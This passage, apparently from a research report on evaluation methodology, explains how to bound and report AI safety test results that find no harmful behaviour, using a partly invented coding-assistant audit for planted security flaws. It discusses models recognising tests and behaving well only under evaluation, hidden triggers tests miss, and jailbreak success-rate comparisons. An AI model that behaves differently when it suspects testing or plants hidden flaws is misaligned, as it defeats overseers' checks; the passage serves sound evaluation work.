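| Share of known examples that the scorer caught | Missed hits look like clean outputs | Essential |
| Conditions tested, partly tested and untested | The bound does not cover untested conditions | Essential |
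| Signs of evaluation awareness, and how testers looked for them | The model may have behaved well because it recognised the test | Essential |
| Search effort, including earlier and abandoned runs | The published run may be the best of several | Essential |
| What the testers fixed before the run | They may have adjusted the rules to fit the result | Essential |
| Results on positive and negative controls | They show whether the test could have found the behaviour | Essential for a claim of absence |
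| Correlation between related inputs | It changes the bound | Seldom measurable from a clean run, so state an assumption |
| Rate of apparent hits on acceptable models | The Bayes factor depends on it | Seldom measurable precisely, so give an upper limit |
| Difference between test inputs and real use | It decides whether the result applies to users | Seldom measurable before release |
| Probability that the battery contained the trigger | It limits the Bayes factor | A judgement, so give the reasons |

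Developers can easily leave out search effort because it does not appear in the final data. If the assistant's true flaw rate is 0.57%, a battery of 520 independent tasks finds no flaws 5% of the time. A developer who runs ten such batteries has a 40% chance of getting at least one clean result to publish. Selection can also happen without any wish to mislead. If testers find a flaw and the developer trains the assistant not to repeat it, a clean second run on similar tasks mainly shows that the training worked on tasks of that kind.

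Writing the scoring rule in advance matters most when some outputs are borderline. If the testers decide afterwards that a single ambiguous output was harmless, the upper bound falls from 0.91% to 0.57% and the reported result changes from one flaw to none. Kaur recommends that testers register the harm categories, the rates they want to detect, the sampling method and the decision criteria before anyone decides on deployment.

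### The Claude 2 model card

In Kaur's example of Claude 2, described earlier, Anthropic reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts, but not how many of the 1,640 responses, five per prompt, were harmful. If the testers flagged a prompt whenever at least one of its responses was harmful, each flagged prompt had between one and five harmful responses. Anthropic noted that about half of the responses to one of them were affected, which means two or three, so the total is between 5 and 18, or 0.30% to 1.10% of all responses. If the testers instead flagged prompts by their average score, some of the other 324 prompts might also have had a harmful response, and the total could be higher.

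If no cases had been flagged, the missing information would have been harder to notice. Zero in 328 prompts gives a 95% upper bound of 0.91%. A reader who treated all 1,640 responses as independent trials would have calculated 0.18%, and could not have recognized the mistake from the published count.

### What developers publish

Kaur also reviewed nine public documents about models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including the Claude 2 model card. She found exact counts of both harmful cases and trials for only one measured outcome. None of the documents described how much related results depended on one another. She calls the review preliminary, and its most recent document dates from May 2025, so it does not show how developers report results today.

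The 2026 evaluations described earlier had different gaps. UK AISI did not report the number of runs or the grader's detection rate, and Anthropic did not estimate how much Claude Mythos 5.2's suspicion of a test changed its results. Both organisations discussed evaluation awareness, which Kaur's template omits, but two cases are too few to show a trend.

Public benchmarks are also often published without stating the limits of their coverage. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 72 (34%) stated which risks they left out, and that 79% relied mainly or entirely on the share of outputs that passed or failed. They advise evaluators to call this share an "observed frequency" rather than a "probability", because readers may apply a probability to situations the benchmark never covered. For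 example, an evaluator who found no planted flaws in 520 tasks can accurately report an observed frequency of zero, but not that the probability of a planted flaw is zero.

### What reporting standards require

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed of the current standards. It covers reports on whether models have dangerous chemical or biological capabilities. The paper describes tests for dangerous capabilities as a key part of companies' safety policies and of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Each of STREAM's 28 criteria has a minimum requirement that earns half a point and a stricter one that earns a full point. The table gives the six criteria most relevant to a null result.

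| Subject | Minimum requirement | Further requirement for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling a capability in or out | State whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability | Give the score ranges that would indicate either, justify them, and state whether the evaluators set them before or after the run |
| Number of items | State how many unique items the model attempted | If these were a subset, give the size of the full test and explain the selection |
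| Safeguards | State which were active and whether testers tried to bypass them | Describe how rigorous the attempts were, or explain why there were none |
| Automated scorer | State whether anyone compared it with human experts or another scorer | Give a measure of agreement and state whether the comparison covered all items, or explain why there was none |
| Uncertainty | Give a suitable measure, such as a confidence interval or standard error | Give the number of runs, and put the uncertainty in text, a table or a labelled graph |
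| Evidence that would have changed the conclusion | State what results or other evidence would have done so | State whether the evaluators registered this beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party |

Two of these requirements work badly when there are no hits. The misleading "0% ± 0%" described earlier might seem to satisfy the uncertainty criterion. A strict reader could object that it is not a suitable measure of uncertainty, but reporting the exact upper bound would avoid the argument.

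Agreement between scorers is also misleading. A scorer that never flags anything agrees perfectly with a person who reads 520 clean programs and flags none. Cohen's kappa, one of the statistics McCaslin and colleagues suggest, corrects for chance agreement but is undefined when neither scorer flags anything. The developer has to add known flaws to the sample to learn whether the scorer can find them.

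McCaslin and colleagues also explain that a model probably lacks a capability if it does worse than a novice on a test much easier than the real task. An adversarial evaluation can use similar reasoning only if it nearly always catches models known to have the behaviour. STREAM does not require reports to include results on such models or signs of evaluation awareness. It applies to benchmarks, and McCaslin and colleagues say it is not sufficient for red-teaming. They add that a report on a poor evaluation can still meet the whole standard, because the standard covers only how well the report describes the evaluation.

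Some of its rules would still suit adversarial evaluations. All the required information must be in one document, so a developer can't leave the number of trials to a separate paper. A developer may withhold dangerous details, such as working attacks, if an independent body sees them and the report includes that body's statement.

Government guidance is less specific to null results. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited comments until the end of March 2026 on draft practices for automated benchmark evaluations of language models. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". Elsewhere, NIST notes that some presentations of benchmark results leave out error bars. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice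 Document* (2026) also focuses on automated evaluations, from designing the protocol to debugging the run.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends generalised linear mixed models, which can separate differences between questions from other sources of variation. Like Miller's correction for related questions, this method fails on a clean run. The usual fitting method keeps pushing the estimated rate towards zero without settling on a finite value for the statistical model's main parameter, so the developer would again need prior assumptions or results from other AI models.

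### When two models both score zero

Developers often want to compare models as well as describe one. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine when two attack success rates can be compared. An attack success rate is the share of harmful goals that an attack achieves. They give two conditions that together are enough:

1. Conceptual coherence: the rates estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare.
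2. Measurement validity: each rate accurately measures the quantity it is supposed to measure.

Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a study that compared two ways of getting round the safety training of Llama 2 13B. It reported a success rate of 89% for one method and 31% for the other. With the first method, the researchers drew 392 responses to each request and scored the most promising one, but with the second they drew only one response. If each response has a 1% chance of succeeding, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will succeed, so the difference in rates does not show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent unaltered harmful requests to the smaller Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once.

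Two assistants can both score zero after unequal testing. Suppose testers draw one output per task from assistant A and 392 from assistant B, and find no planted flaws in either. If each output on a task had a 1% chance of containing a flaw, that task would look clean 99% of the time for A but only 2% of the time for B, so B has passed a much harder test. But if the testers developed their attacks against A and reused them on B, B's zero could mean only that the attacks do not transfer.

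The second condition depends partly on the scorer. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the scorer catches, and f the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags. On average,

measured rate = t × α + f × (1 − α)

In one example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each have a true rate of 50%, and the scorer judges 80% of each model's outputs correctly. The measured rates average 60% for one model and 46% for the other because the scorer makes different kinds of mistakes on them. The paper cites evidence that this happens in practice, such as scorers that often mistook a distinctive safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one.

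If the scorer raises no false alarms (f = 0), the upper bound on the true rate is the upper bound on the measured rate divided by t, the fraction of flaws the scorer catches. Suppose it catches 90% of the flaws that A plants but 30% of B's, perhaps because it handles B's writing style poorly. If it flags nothing in 520 tasks from each, the upper bounds on the true rates are 0.64% for A and 1.9% for B.

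The inputs have to be valid too. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities and found only one that would clearly breach OpenAI's policy if the model complied. If only one in ten of the 520 coding tasks gave the model a real chance to plant a flaw, the test would have 52 useful trials and a bound of 5.6%.

Even a perfectly matched test with a perfect scorer would not show that A and B are equally safe. The results would be compatible with a flaw rate of one in 200 for A and one in a million for B, which is 5,000 times lower. A developer could say that neither model planted a flaw under the same test, and that the upper bound on each model's flaw rate is 0.57%.

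### A completed report for the coding assistant

The following report fills in the essential fields for the 520-task evaluation, using the scorer check and the controls from earlier sections. The remaining details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | An exploitable security flaw that the user did not request and the assistant did not mention, whether or not it looked deliberate |
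| Model | Version 3 of the assistant, with the settings and safeguards that users get |
| Trials | 520 tasks with one output each, made from 52 scenarios with ten wordings each |
| Hits | 0 |
| Scoring | A second model read every program and flagged 14. A person examined those and found no exploitable flaw. When we inserted flaws into 50 sound programs, this procedure caught 45. |
| Upper bound | 1.0%, assuming a correlation of 0.1 between wordings of the same scenario and a scorer that catches 80% of flaws, the lower limit from our check. This combines two 95% limits, so the overall confidence is at least 90%. With independent tasks and a perfect scorer, the bound would be 0.57% at 95% confidence. |
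| Failed tasks | 508 programs passed their functional tests and 12 did not. There were no refusals. |
| Controls | The test caught nine of ten copies that a colleague had trained to plant flaws under conditions unknown to us. It raised no false alarms on ten clean copies. None of the copies had a trigger that appears only in large codebases. |
| Tested conditions | Short exercises in a single file |
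| Partly tested conditions | Encryption, requests in French, tasks that name a company |
| Untested conditions | Large codebases, languages other than English and French, a stated year, the user's location, secret codes |
| Evaluation awareness | The assistant wrote in 26 outputs that the task might be a test. Without these, 494 clean outputs remain. Linear probes at three layers did not separate test tasks from real requests beyond the limit we had set. |
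| Search effort | Two people spent three weeks writing tasks. Nobody attacked the assistant interactively. We scored no other battery on version 3. |
| Fixed in advance | The tasks, their number, the scoring rule and the form of the claim. We chose the correlation after the run, from results on the trained copies. |
| Claim | On short, single-file tasks like these, version 3 plants flaws in fewer than 1.0% of cases, under the assumptions above. We make no claim about other kinds of task. |

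The fields affect one another. The earlier coverage table listed encryption as tested because 40 tasks involved it, but that status required at least 29 independent tasks. If the 40 tasks are rewordings of only four scenarios, encryption is at best partly tested. Defining the behaviour as any unmentioned flaw, including an honest mistake, avoids a dispute about intent, but it would also make a hit weaker evidence of sabotage than the word "planted" suggests.

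### What a reviewer should accept

A reviewer can send a conclusion back for revision if the developer could support it by adding information or narrowing the wording. The reviewer should reject a conclusion that no result from this kind of test could support.

| Conclusion | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "We found no planted flaws in 520 short tasks." | Accept | This is what the testers observed, and the report describes how well they could see flaws |
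| "On tasks like these, the flaw rate is below 1.0%, under our stated assumptions." | Accept | The bound follows from the counts, the scorer check and the stated correlation |
| "The test would catch 90% of assistants that plant flaws." | Send back | The figure comes from ten trained copies, and its 95% lower bound is 61% |
| "Fewer than 1% of users' requests will lead to a planted flaw." | Send back | The developer has not shown that the tasks resemble users' requests, which include large codebases |
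| "Version 3 is safer than version 2." | Send back | The report has no results for version 2 |
| "Version 3 is as safe as a rival that also scored zero." | Send back | The developer must show that the tests and scorers were comparable, and claim only similar upper bounds |
| "The assistant never plants flaws." | Refuse | No finite battery covers every condition |
| "The assistant is unable to plant flaws." | Refuse | The testers never tried to make it do so |

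Finding no flaws in version 3 would be a significant improvement over version 2, in a one-sided test at the 5% level, only if version 2 had shown at least five flaws on the same battery, assuming the tasks were independent. If version 2 had shown three, the p-value would be about 0.12.

If a count is missing, a reviewer can sometimes calculate the least favourable bound, such as the 5.6% for 52 scenarios. But a missing detection rate could be as low as zero, in which case the null result provides no evidence, so the reviewer has to ask for a control. Kaur proposes that independent evaluators judge whether a test's power, coverage and checks on generalisation are good enough for the claim, and they could do this before the developer runs the test.

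### Combining a null result with other evidence

As with the evidence against scheming, a reviewer with several clean results should multiply their Bayes factors only if the tests would fail for unrelated reasons. If the tests share an assumption, such as that the model does not recognise them as tests, the reviewer should apply the doubt about that assumption once, to the combined result.

Suppose the assistant plants flaws, and let a be the probability that it recognises none of three batteries as tests. Otherwise it recognises all three and behaves well throughout. If it recognises none, the batteries miss the behaviour with probabilities m₁, m₂ and m₃, independently of one another. The probability that all three come back clean is

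(1 − a) + a × m₁ × m₂ × m₃

With a = 0.8 and miss rates of 40%, 30% and 25%, and no false alarms on a clean model, the results are:

| Evidence | Chance of a clean result if the assistant plants flaws | Bayes factor for absence |
|---|---|---|
| First battery alone | 52% | 1.9 |
| Second battery alone | 44% | 2.3 |
| Third battery alone | 40% | 2.5 |
| All three, wrongly treated as independent | 9.2% | 10.9 |
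| All three, with the shared doubt counted once | 22.4% | 4.5 |

The factor can't exceed 5, however many batteries of this kind the developer adds. Kaur reaches a similar conclusion from information theory. If a model adopts a single policy for behaving under test, every test result depends on that policy, so the results together can't provide more information about the model's safety than the policy does. She leaves open how to combine the limits of different kinds of evidence, such as benchmarks, interpretability findings and trials with human users.

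The probe results from the previous section are evidence about whether the assistant recognises tests, so they change the value of a. If they raised it from 0.8 to 0.9, the combined Bayes factor would rise from 4.5 to 7.9. They should not also be multiplied in as a fourth factor, because that would count the same finding twice.

A reviewer can multiply the combined Bayes factor by that of a new piece of evidence if the new evidence doesn't share the weaknesses of the rest. For example, if the developer inspected code that the assistant had already written for users, test recognition would be much less of a problem. A clean inspection with a Bayes factor of 3 would raise the combined factor from 4.5 to 13.4. However, if the inspection used the same scorer as the batteries, the scorer might miss the same subtle flaws in all four results, and the reviewer would have to treat that as another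 shared doubt.

A reviewer's prior can also rest on the same untested assumption as the new result. For example, a reviewer might think version 3 is unlikely to plant flaws because version 2 passed the same battery of tests. If the battery includes no large codebases, neither clean result should make the reviewer more confident that version 3 doesn't plant flaws in them.
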